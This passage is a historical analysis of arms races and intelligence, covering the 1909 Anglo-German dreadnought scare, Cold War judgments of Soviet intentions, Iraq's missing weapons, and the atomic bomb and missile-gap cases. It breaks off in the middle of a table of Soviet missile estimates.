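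In many research races, firms keep their progress secret. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models races in which each competitor's hidden progress changes at random over time. A competitor that waits may improve its innovation, but it cannot see whether a rival is about to move first. The paper finds that stronger patent rights do not necessarily lead firms to disclose more.

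Stafford and Trager studied pacts in which a leader shares discoveries in return for a laggard's restraint. The threat of a renewed race enforces these pacts, because the laggard can start racing again if the leader stops sharing. A promise of money may be less credible, because a leader that has pulled far enough ahead no longer has a reason to pay. Shared knowledge helps the laggard stay close enough to remain a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

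When the rewards of being ahead are high, a pact is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader very far ahead has little to fear and so little reason to share. Accurate information about the gap could therefore end a pact as well as make one possible. Stafford and Trager found that the pact does not require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

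## Why intelligence services measure capabilities better than intentions

A modeler can choose what each side knows, but real governments usually know more about what a rival has built than about what it intends to do. This is a problem because knowing each other's capabilities can push evenly matched rivals to cut corners, while knowing each other's intentions could let two frightened but peaceful states stop arming.

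### Garrisons and plans

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013), an archival study of how governments judge their adversaries, quotes the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal on why a large army is hard to hide. Its forces live in identifiable garrisons, have to exercise from time to time, and are usually too numerous to conceal. Armed forces also change slowly. A battleship took two or three years to build, so a naval attaché who miscounted the hulls one year could correct the mistake the next.

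Only a few people may know of a plan to attack. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (Rosato 2015) notes that even in the United States only a handful of people know the plans for using force against major rivals, and they can lie if anyone asks. Their plans can also change overnight. A hostile government can easily talk peacefully, and a peaceful one may talk tough to deter an attack.

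A state's intentions also depend on what it expects others to do. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) gives the example of North Korea's invasion of South Korea in 1950. Western leaders thought it showed that Stalin would run high risks to expand communist territory. It now seems clear that he approved the invasion only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. Someone who had seen his plans but did not know what he expected the United States to do would still have misjudged him.

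Even the archives sometimes do not settle why a government acted. Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 looks defensive at first, because he feared for the security of both Cuba and the Soviet Union. Later research, which Jervis summarises, suggests that he also wanted to use the missiles to pressure West Berlin, which looks offensive. But he probably wanted that pressure mainly to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and to prop up East Germany, which looks defensive again.

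### What analysts and leaders look at

Yarhi-Milo asked which evidence people use to judge an adversary's intentions. She compared British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviews with former officials. In each case she checked whether opinions of the adversary's aims changed when its forces changed, when it did something costly such as invading or leaving a country, or at some other time. She also noted which evidence people cited. She did not assess whether they were right, because that would require proof of what the adversary's leaders intended.

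The intelligence services mostly counted weapons. The British Chiefs of Staff reasoned that Germany would not risk war until its forces were ready, and in April 1938 they estimated that this would not happen before January 1942. Germany went to war in September 1939. The British military attaché in Berlin did better, predicting in November 1938 that war was likely the following autumn. But he too reasoned from military readiness, because he thought the German army would then be at its most efficient.

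Yarhi-Milo argues that intelligence services infer intentions from weapons because they put most of their resources into tracking weapons and know them best. Assumptions about intentions can still influence estimates of capabilities. American analysts used beliefs about Soviet aims to estimate Soviet capabilities, then used those estimates as evidence of Soviet aims. In the 1980s they overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending, which helped make the Soviet Union look more hostile than it was.

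Political leaders relied more on personal impressions and dramatic events. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler three times in 1938 and thought him "a man who could be relied upon" once he had given his word. Chamberlain changed his mind in March 1939, when Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia and broke promises he had made to him personally. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 similarly changed Carter's mind about the Soviets, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still believed they were merely opportunists.

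Some people judged Hitler's intentions correctly. By mid-1934 Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, had concluded from Hitler's writings, German speeches and the militarisation of German society that Hitler was determined to change the order in eastern Europe soon. But Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin from 1937, knew the Nazi leaders personally and thought they meant Britain no harm. The Cabinet had both opinions but no agreed way to tell which was more accurate.

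Leaders sometimes treat military strength as important evidence of another state's intentions. For *Identifying intentions*, Rostoks (2017) interviewed ten senior Latvian decision-makers, who regarded Russia's military capabilities as crucial evidence. They also looked at its domestic politics and its breaches of international agreements. Even so, Latvia neglected defence spending after it joined NATO in 2004, while Russia was modernising its forces.

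### How much confidence a state needs

Rosato argues that great powers cannot be confident that their rivals have peaceful intentions. In his view, democratic institutions are weak evidence of such intentions because leaders can use their authority and privileged information to get round a peaceful public. Large arms cuts might be stronger evidence, but states rarely make them because they would be left vulnerable. Buying defensive weapons is also weak evidence, since great powers need a mixture of weapons, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 states could not tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Even if a state could prove that it was peaceful today, it could not prove what it would want in ten years. Rosato therefore expects fierce competition between the United States and China if China keeps rising.

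*Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) examines pairs of states that other scholars say trusted each other, including Germany and Russia in the Bismarck era and Britain and the United States around 1900. It argues that these states were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security as a result.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) disputed this in *Correspondence*. According to Rostoks, Glaser and Kydd argued that a rational state should cooperate once its belief that the other side will do the same passes a certain threshold, even if it is not nearly certain.

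In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to arm, that threshold was a one in three chance that the rival was an aggressor. Suppose a peaceful state puts the chance at 40 percent, and the rival then cuts its army. If nine in ten peaceful governments would make such a cut and six in ten aggressors would imitate them, the chance that the rival is an aggressor falls to 31 percent. This is below the threshold, so the state can hold off arming even though it still has plenty of doubt.

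Mark Haas and John Owen, who took part in the same exchange, pointed out that states also make frequent and serious mistakes about capabilities. A government that counted weapons instead of judging intentions could therefore still be badly mistaken.

### Gorbachev's cuts

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev provided a good test of this dispute in December 1988. He told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops within two years without asking for anything in return. It would also withdraw 50,000 troops from eastern Europe and give up 10,000 tanks.

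The announcement surprised American intelligence. According to the CIA's *At Cold War's End* (1999), a collection of declassified estimates with a historical introduction, the agency's head of Soviet analysis told Congress that if his staff had predicted such an offer a week earlier, people would have called them crazy. His analysts had counted Soviet divisions for years but did not foresee the decision to disband some of them.

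American officials reached different conclusions about Soviet aims at different times, as Yarhi-Milo and the CIA history show.

| Who | When they accepted that Soviet aims had changed | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz | Spring 1988 | Withdrawal from Afghanistan, political reforms and personal meetings |
| Authors of the national intelligence estimates | Mid-1989 | Mainly Soviet military strength |
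| President Bush and his advisers | Late 1989 | Whether Gorbachev's actions matched his words |
| Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger | Never | Gorbachev's commitment to communism |

Reagan and Shultz had thus changed their minds before the cuts. Others were still suspicious afterward, including Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, who thought the speech had little military significance. He feared that Gorbachev might be more dangerous than earlier Soviet leaders, whose aggression had at least kept the West from wishful thinking.

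Doubting Gorbachev's motives was reasonable, because the weak Soviet economy gave even a hostile leader a reason to save money. Analysts had explained his earlier offers this way.

The cuts provided clearer evidence about what Soviet forces could do. In 1985 American analysts estimated that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could supply an offensive in central Europe for 60 to 90 days. By 1989 they had lowered the estimate to 30 to 45 days, and they expected four to five weeks' warning of the kind of attack Pact planners would prefer. NATO was therefore somewhat safer whether or not Gorbachev was sincere. This partly answers Rosato's point about future intentions, because a more hostile successor would have needed time to rebuild the forces.

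The rivalry did calm down, and the two sides signed a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 1990 and one on strategic nuclear weapons in 1991. But in his chapter *The End of the Cold War*, Rosato argues that neither side came close to trusting the other, and that the Soviet Union stopped competing because it could no longer afford to. The CIA history partly supports him. The Bush administration doubted that Gorbachev would last, so it sought agreements that would survive him while working to reduce the Soviet presence in eastern Europe and bring a united Germany into NATO.

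Rosato seems right that the two governments never became certain of each other, but they still made agreements that limited their forces. This fits Glaser and Kydd's idea of a threshold better than the claim that uncertainty makes fierce competition almost inevitable. It is unclear from this case how much of the calm came from reassurance and how much from Soviet weakness, since both increased together.

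### Iraq's missing weapons

Estimates of capabilities can also be badly wrong. Britain overestimated the German dreadnought programme in 1909, and in the late 1950s the United States feared a missile gap that did not exist. The error about Iraq in 2002 was worse. That October, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion of March 2003, found no chemical or biological stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

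A few tons of chemical agent are much easier to hide than a fleet, and analysts had lacked good sources since United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998. They knew that Saddam Hussein had once owned such weapons and lied about them, so they tended to take missing evidence as a sign that he had hidden the weapons well. They were relying on a belief about his intentions because they knew too little about his capabilities.

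The mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons supplied the main public argument for the war. Accurate information would have removed that argument and might have calmed officials who mainly feared the weapons. It would have done less to change the minds of those who wanted to overthrow Saddam anyway. Some accurate information was available before the invasion, because inspectors had returned in November 2002, searched hundreds of sites and found no stockpiles. The American government distrusted Saddam too much to find this reassuring. He also had a reason to leave some doubt, because he wanted Iran to think he might still be armed.

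### Japan's bargaining limit

Intentions are easier to learn when a government writes them in messages that can be intercepted. At the Washington naval conference, which opened in November 1921, the United States proposed that Japan have six tons of battleships and battlecruisers for every ten American tons. Japan's delegates asked for seven. American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading Japan's messages and learned that Tokyo had told its delegates to try for six and a half and, if necessary, to accept six in exchange for limits on fortifications in the Pacific. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, held out for six and got it, and the treaty froze most fortifications in the western Pacific.

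Hughes was in much the same position as state A in the earlier bargaining example when A knows B's strength. He could insist on the lowest terms Japan would accept with little risk that the talks would collapse. The treaty then halted the battleship race for more than a decade, although the navies kept competing in cruisers.

It is less clear how much of this calm came from the codebreaking. Japan was already prepared to accept six, so the decrypts may have affected the treaty's terms more than the chance of reaching one. Many Japanese naval officers thought Japan needed at least seven for its defence and resented the result. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Telegrams that revealed Japan's limit in one negotiation could not show what a later government would want.

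### Soviet fear in 1983

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Early in 1984 Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, reported on Soviet fears of an attack. The CIA played down the danger in a review that year. But in 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board gave weight to Gordievsky's account in a report that concluded the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive, the research organisation that obtained the report, considers it strong evidence that the danger was real.

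Miles (2020) disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He found that Project RYaN, the Soviet intelligence effort that had supposedly raised fears of a surprise attack, was nowhere near operational at the time, and that Warsaw Pact observers were fairly relaxed about the exercise.

Reagan took the possibility of Soviet fear seriously, although his intelligence services remained divided. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that he wondered whether the Soviets were "scared of us" and wanted to discuss it with them face to face. Learning about this fear probably made him keener to talk, and in that sense it calmed the rivalry, but Yarhi-Milo found that he still considered Soviet aims expansionist until mid-1987. If Miles is right, the reports that encouraged Reagan to talk also exaggerated how frightened the Soviets had been, and a more accurate account might have done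 less good.

### Why better collection can widen the gap

A government that buys more satellites and sensors will probably learn much more about its rival's military capabilities but only a little more about its intentions. If both rivals do this, they may discover that they are closely matched without learning whether either would stop racing if the other did.

Spies and codebreakers can narrow the gap, as Gordievsky and Yardley showed. But a government cannot simply buy more sources like these, and its leaders may not believe what it learns from them.

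Better collection plausibly widens the gap between what intelligence services know about capabilities and what they know about intentions, but this is not well established. The inference rests mainly on what is easy to observe and on a few cases. Yarhi-Milo's study shows which evidence analysts used but not how often they were right, and all her cases involve Western democracies judging non-democratic rivals. The inference is strongest for fleets, missile silos and armoured divisions, which are hard to hide. It is weaker for small stocks of chemical weapons, and perhaps for unreleased AI systems.

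## The Anglo-German naval race and the 1909 dreadnought scare

In 1909 the British government badly overestimated how many modern battleships Germany would have by 1912, even though fleets are hard to hide and much of what British intelligence had reported was true. The mistake helped persuade Britain to build eight of its own, after ministers argued over whether to order four or six.

### A fleet meant to win concessions

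In 1898 the German parliament, the Reichstag, passed a Navy Law that provided for 19 battleships, seven of them new. A second law in 1900 raised the number to 38. Because these laws fixed the size of the fleet years in advance, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office, did not have to negotiate with the Reichstag over every ship.

Tirpitz aimed for two large German warships to every three British ones, according to the historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015). His "risk theory" was that a fleet of this size, even if it lost, could damage the Royal Navy so badly that Britain could no longer hold off its other rivals. He expected Britain to make concessions and treat Germany as an equal world power rather than take that risk.

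The plan could fail if Britain reacted strongly while the German fleet was still small. Britain might attack and destroy the fleet in harbour, as it had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807, or build more ships of its own. Tirpitz therefore had good reason to play down the build-up. He assured the Kaiser that the 1908 navy bill looked as small and harmless as possible.

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much more powerful than earlier battleships that Britain and Germany began to measure their naval strength mainly in "dreadnoughts", a term that also covered the new battle cruisers. Britain's large lead in older ships lost much of its value. The historian Lawrence Sondhaus compares dreadnoughts to intercontinental missiles because governments counted both in much the same way. Germany planned three large ships a year under a 1906 law, and a 1908 law raised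 this to four a year until 1911.

Meanwhile Britain's Liberal government was trying to save money. Its predecessors had planned four large ships a year, but the Liberals laid down only eight in three years, while Germany laid down eleven. In July 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that Britain had hoped to set an example (Hansard, *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, 1909). Germany did not follow it. According to the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, the Germans said they would build the same number of ships whether Britain built a hundred dreadnoughts or none.

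### What British intelligence saw

In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, Seligmann (2010) used British naval papers to work out what the Admiralty knew and when. British naval attachés in Berlin had been touring German shipyards for years. In 1906 one of them, Commander Philip Dumas, estimated that at full capacity the yards could build nine battleships and three battle cruisers in two years and nine months. This caused little alarm at first, because big guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls. But the arms company Krupp, which made most of the German navy's heavy guns, was enlarging its works at Essen, and Dumas saw the new workshops himself.

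H. H. Mulliner, the manager of the arms company Coventry Ordnance Works, also told the government about Krupp's expansion in 1906. He became famous in 1909, when he complained in *The Times* about how the Admiralty had treated him. His story made it easy to believe that arms manufacturers had invented the German threat. But Seligmann found that the Admiralty already knew about the expansion and distrusted Mulliner because his company would profit from new British ships. A senior officer who read his first report wanted confirmation from "an unprejudiced source".

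In July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, estimated that Germany would soon be able to start eight or nine battleships a year and finish each within three years. The Admiralty had recently put Britain's own maximum at six a year. Slade's estimate was evidence only of what Germany could do. As McKenna later told Parliament (Hansard, 1909), Germany needed larger works just to carry out the 1908 law.

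Evidence of what Germany was doing began to arrive that summer. Dumas later recalled telling the Admiralty in early August that Germany was starting two of its 1909 ships slightly early, almost entirely to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. A letter from Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, supports his memory. Ten days after the meeting, Fisher wrote to McKenna about a report that Germany would lay down an extra dreadnought because its dockyards were short of work.

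In October a Berlin newspaper reported that the navy had already ordered two battleships that it was not supposed to order until April 1909. Captain Herbert Heath, who had succeeded Dumas, confirmed this and added in November that the builders were collecting materials. The Schichau shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, which he took as a sign that it was hiding something.

In February 1909 the Admiralty turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and senior manager at the arms company Vickers. The Schichau shipyard turned him away, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms companies used in a year. Vickers would profit from new British ships,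 so Dawson was not a neutral source, but Heath had reported the early contracts before Dawson went to Germany.

### How four ships became eight

The Admiralty assumed that if Germany started ships early, it would also finish them early. Sir Alfred Winsloe, an admiral on its board, calculated in a private letter that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912, and could have 21 if it did the same the next year. Britain's policy was to have more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined, and it now seemed possible that Germany alone would overtake Britain.

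McKenna had a reputation for opposing military spending, and the Prime Minister, H. H. Asquith, had appointed him largely to keep the navy's costs down. He now asked for six new dreadnoughts, and later for eight. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, who wanted the money for social reform, led the opposition in the Cabinet and held out for four. The admirals threatened to resign. In February Asquith arranged a compromise under which Britain would order four ships, and four more if it needed them.

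McKenna and Asquith explained the danger to Parliament on 16 March. McKenna admitted that the government did not know how fast Germany was building, although it had recently thought it knew. The Spectator (1909), a weekly magazine, found the official forecasts too confused and tentative to discuss. The Conservative opposition, the Navy League and much of the public demanded all eight ships at once, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait".

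On 29 March the Conservatives moved a vote of censure. Their speaker, Arthur Lee, said that Britain had to prepare for what Germany could do, because a statement of German intentions might be out of date within a week, while a battleship took at least two years to build. Grey replied, according to Hansard's *Vote of Censure*, that Germany had told him it would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. It had promised contracts for two ships early, but they would not be ready even for trials before April 1912. At about the same time, Tirpitz told the Reichstag that he had promised the contracts early to get a better price.

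Grey believed that the Germans meant what they said but noted that they were free to change their minds. He also said that a lack of information could be a reason to build, because the government would resolve any doubt in favor of national safety. Asquith promised to order the four extra ships if Germany kept speeding up its shipbuilding or concealed what it was doing.

McKenna announced the extra ships on 26 July, citing mainly new Italian and Austrian plans to build four dreadnoughts each. When the Irish MP John Dillon asked whether Germany had kept its word, McKenna complained that it had laid down one ship early. About a week later a German newspaper, the *Cologne Gazette*, admitted this, according to a cable in *The German Navy* on Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Britain built all eight ships, and New Zealand and Australia paid for two more.

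### Ten German ships

Germany had only ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, according to Seligmann. The table compares this with earlier estimates. Asquith's figures come from Hansard's record of a 1910 debate, in which Dillon read out the previous year's forecast.

| Estimate | German dreadnoughts in spring 1912 |
|---|---|
| British assumption before the scare | At most 13 |
| Winsloe's letter | 17, possibly 21 |
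| Asquith, March 1909 | Certainly 11, perhaps 13, conceivably 17 |
| German assurance to Grey | Fewer than 13 |
| Asquith, 1910 | 13 |
| Ships actually ready | 10 |

Even the number Asquith had called certain was too high. Germany had started two ships early but finished neither ahead of schedule. By March 1910 it had given 8 April 1912 as the official completion date for both, McKenna told Parliament (Hansard, 1910).

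Seligmann thinks the Admiralty misjudged the speed of German building because its informants had seen only the most impressive part of the industry. The yards and gun factories were excellent, but the navy kept making hasty design changes, and inspections were often late. Armour plate also arrived late, because its makers had a monopoly and the navy could not easily pressure them. As a result, large ships took 36 to 40 months to build.

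Asquith told Parliament in 1910 that Germany had taken 26 to 33 months to build each of its first five dreadnoughts. He was counting from when the keel was laid, which may explain part of the difference.

According to Hansard (1911), McKenna defended himself by saying that his facts had been strictly accurate and that he took full responsibility for his inferences from them. Another MP asked whether the inference would be right this time. McKenna's defence slightly overstated the accuracy of the government's facts. Asquith had told Parliament that Germany had brought forward four ships, but Germany admitted promising early contracts for only two, and Grey conceded that the Admiralty had assumed the same might also be true of the others. Churchill, who succeeded McKenna, said in Hansard (1912) that McKenna's claim about the speed of German building had referred to the potential rate, not the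 actual one.

### Error, lobbying or sound intelligence

Lloyd George dismissed the reports of secret building as "contractors' gossip", and several historians have shared his doubts. Seligmann cites A. J. A. Morris, who thought the fear rested on assumption and suspicion, and Paul Kennedy, who played down the intelligence because Germany did not build faster in the end. Nicholas Lambert has argued more generally that the Admiralty exploited public fear of Germany to get money. By contrast, Arthur Marder, whose history of the Royal Navy in Fisher's time began to appear in 1961, took the Admiralty's alarm seriously and put the German challenge at the centre of British naval policy.

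Seligmann argues that the intelligence was good and that the Admiralty believed it. The early contracts were real, as Tirpitz admitted. Winsloe gave the same forecast in a private letter, where he had no reason to mislead anyone. McKenna risked his career by reversing his position on naval spending. Seligmann also cites an internal Admiralty publication from 1913 that still dated the contracts to autumn 1908. This is evidence that the Admiralty believed in the early contracts, but it doesn't show that the Admiralty had believed Germany would have 17 ships.

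On the whole, Seligmann's account of the months up to March 1909 is convincing. The Admiralty drew a mistaken but sincere conclusion from mostly accurate reports. Arms manufacturers supplied some of the evidence but did not invent the early contracts. His evidence is less helpful about the decision in July, when ministers had the German assurances and also faced pressure from the public and the opposition.

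Historians also disagree about how much Germany mattered to British policy. Seligmann and Epkenhans (2024), in *Surpassing the German Challenge*, describe 1908 as the start of an extremely tense period between the two countries. But Bönker notes that many historians of the Royal Navy now give the rivalry less weight, because Britain was also preparing to defend its empire against other powers. If these historians are right, better information about Germany alone would have changed British plans less than the speeches of 1909 suggest.

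### What accurate knowledge would have changed

Britain would probably have built more slowly if it had accurately known Germany's capacity. The Admiralty was right that Germany's yards and gun works had grown, but it would have had less reason to hurry if it had known about the late armour and the design changes. Britain might still have built almost as many ships in the long run. Grey pointed out that the German programme would eventually produce 33 dreadnoughts, so Britain would need a larger modern fleet, and only the timing was in doubt.

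Knowing that Germany would not finish its ships early might have prevented the scare. Without the four extra ships, Britain expected to have 16 dreadnoughts in April 1912, one fewer than Asquith's highest estimate for Germany but six more than Germany really had. Uncertainty also led Britain to build more, because the government wanted to be safe against the highest plausible number. If Britain had been certain that Germany would have 13 ships, for example, it could have planned for 13 instead of 17.

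By July, however, better information no longer stopped the extra ships. Grey had already passed on the German assurances, and in April McKenna had cited German press reports that the navy would not invite bids for its other two 1909 ships until late summer (Hansard, 1909). In 1911 the MP Robert Harcourt asked why the government had still arranged to have 20 ships instead of 16, and McKenna said the question was too complicated for a short answer (Hansard, 1911). Ministers may not have fully believed the assurances, or they may have come to want the ships for other reasons.

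If Dumas remembered correctly, the Admiralty had heard the harmless explanation for the early contracts before the scare began. But Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and when the British learned that he had, they stopped believing what he said about completion dates, even though it was accurate. Fisher told a royal official that Britain needed "a large margin against lying".

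Accurate knowledge of German aims would probably have led Britain to build more ships, at least before 1909. If the Liberals had understood that Tirpitz wanted a fleet strong enough to extract concessions from Britain, they would have had less reason to cut their programme in the hope that Germany would do the same. But the truth might have reassured people who thought Germany was preparing to invade. Both sides had exaggerated fears, as in the spiral model, and Grey had heard that many Germans expected a British attack. The two countries also had a real dispute, however, because Germany wanted a share of world power that Britain did not want to give up.

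The most useful information might have been that Britain would pay whatever it cost to stay ahead, since Tirpitz's plan made little sense if that was true. The Liberal government showed its willingness by raising taxes in the 1909 budget despite a constitutional crisis. If German leaders had known of this willingness earlier, Germany might have built fewer ships, and Britain could then have built fewer as well. The British cuts after 1906 may have misled them. Bönker thinks the race was decided almost as soon as it began. Arthur Balfour, the Conservative leader, said in 1910 that a steady British programme would have avoided much of the panic and friction.

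These are judgements about a single case, and nobody can test what would have happened in 1909 with better intelligence. The case shows that true reports can speed up a race when a government draws the wrong conclusion from them, but not how often this happens. The effect of the intelligence is also hard to separate from the effects of party politics and of the Italian and Austrian ships.

### Attempts to exchange information

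In his speech of 29 March, Grey suggested the British and German admiralties should tell each other directly about their spending and the progress of their ships, perhaps through their naval attachés. At the time, news from the German admiralty had to pass through the German foreign ministry, the German ambassador and Grey himself before it reached the British Admiralty. Grey thought assurances delivered this way would never remove suspicion.

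An exchange of this kind might have prevented the scare of 1909 if it had included completion dates that each side could check. It would have been less useful against sudden changes of policy. Grey noted that Germany could honestly promise not to speed up shipbuilding while stockpiling gun turrets, which would let it build quickly if its policy later changed. The two governments were still discussing an exchange in 1911 but never put one into practice.

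Agreeing to build fewer ships was harder. Grey accepted that any limit would have to leave Britain ahead, and that the German government could hardly tell its public it had helped arrange this. In 1910 Asquith told Parliament that Germany had refused to slow its shipbuilding because that would mean repealing its Navy Law, which German public opinion would not support.

In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to seek an agreement. Germany was willing to accept British naval superiority if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war in which Germany was not the aggressor. Britain refused, since it was already ahead at sea and saw little to gain. Tirpitz also opposed concessions, and another German navy law that year added three battleships. Bönker believes the talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept a deal that put it at a disadvantage.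 By then each government understood fairly well what the other wanted, so more information probably would not have helped.

Churchill then publicly proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start new battleships. Bönker regards such proposals as propaganda.

### How the race eased

The race slowed without a treaty. In 1913 Churchill told Parliament that the two governments practically agreed about the relative size of their fleets for the next three or four years. According to The Spectator, he described this as an independent coincidence of opinion, not a bargain. Germany was struggling to pay for both a large army and a large navy, and the growth of the Russian army made spending on its own army more urgent. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction, and Germany had 26.

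This fits the models in which rivals compete less once they know that one of them is far ahead, although cost and the Russian threat might have slowed German building anyway. Germany's naval leaders were also slow to admit that they had lost, and some still had not when the war began.

Bönker argues that losing the naval race added to German leaders' fear that their country would lose its place as a world power, and that this fear lay behind the risks they took in July 1914. He does not think the race itself caused the decision for war. Knowing that they could not catch up led German leaders to spend less on battleships but did not make them feel safer.

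## The atomic bomb, the missile gap and satellite reconnaissance

On three occasions between 1939 and 1961, Americans feared that a rival was ahead in nuclear arms when it was not. Allied scientists thought Germany might be ahead in building an atomic bomb. US intelligence agencies later overestimated the Soviet bomber force, and then the Soviet missile force. Each time, the United States learned the truth within a few years, so it is possible to see how it responded.

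### The German bomb

Experiments by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany led to the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. According to The New York Review of Books, Allied scientists had good reasons to worry that Germany was ahead, including this discovery. IEER's *Always the Target* recounts that refugees such as Leo Szilard and Hans Bethe joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, to get the bomb before Hitler did.

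In 1942, however, the German authorities decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. The Allies found this out slowly. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they made no great effort to alert the Americans, who did not accept what they were told. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg showing that German work was still at an early stage.

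The Manhattan Project continued after it was clear that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined only to deter Hitler from using such a weapon, so he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to *Rotblat Account*, the most common reason others stayed was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some colleagues also hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

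By then the project also had purposes unrelated to Germany, so news about Germany could not remove every reason for it. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets.

The same news might have mattered more in 1939. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about German research that year, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote this as something he wrote to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt had died in 1945.

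They also use the project to illustrate how fear of a rival can make a side less careful. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some unease remained until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to continue partly to uncertainty about German progress. But the test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain why the Americans took that risk.

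German physicists made the opposite mistake to the one that hurried the Allies. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how the Germans thought they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima. If they had known the truth in 1942, they might have pressed for a larger programme, although Germany had little to spare for one.

### A secret inferred from silence

American physicists began withholding their results on fission around 1940. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched Western journals for responses to a discovery he had helped make two years before. He found none and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

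The silence revealed that a programme probably existed but not how far it had got. It is unclear how much difference Flyorov's letter made, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941. The Soviet Union began a small programme later in 1942 and gave it enormous resources only after Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the open publication of fission research as evidence that scientists cared little about winning while it was uncertain how a bomb could be built. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Yet the Americans began keeping their work secret at about that time, before they could have been sure that cutting corners would gain them anything.

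### From a bomber gap to a missile gap

In July 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 long-range Bison bombers. US Air Force intelligence assumed the Soviets had built about twice as many, and a year later the intelligence agencies predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali said the Soviets had flown the same bombers past repeatedly. The journalist Fred Kaplan treats this as an unconfirmed theory.

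Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, reprints Kaplan's account of how the agency's economists found the mistake. They studied the tail numbers of bombers that attachés had photographed near the Moscow factory. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was therefore making bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

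From July 1956, the CIA's U-2 spy planes also photographed the Soviet Union. Gresham credits them with showing within weeks that the bomber gap did not exist. Kaplan gives more credit to the tail numbers, and he says the Air Force and the CIA were still arguing in 1957. When critics began to warn of a missile gap in 1958, President Eisenhower asked an aide what had become of the missing bombers. The answer made him confident enough to resist demands for a larger build-up. He could not tell his critics about the U-2, so many of them thought him complacent.

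Correcting the bomber estimate did little to change what analysts believed about Soviet aims. They had expected 500 bombers partly because American studies suggested that an attack on the United States would take about that many. When the bombers did not appear, the analysts concluded that the Soviets were going to build missiles instead, and according to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence kept 500 as its estimate of the number of missiles.

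### Forty missiles to four

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. David (2020) notes that American intelligence had missed almost every important Soviet breakthrough of the period. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In a Senate speech on August 14, 1958, Senator John F. Kennedy predicted that the most critical years of the missile gap would be 1960 to 1964 (Kennedy, 1958).

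| When and by whom | Soviet ICBM force in 1961 |
|---|---|
| November 1957, joint estimate | 500 by the end of the year, in a crash programme |
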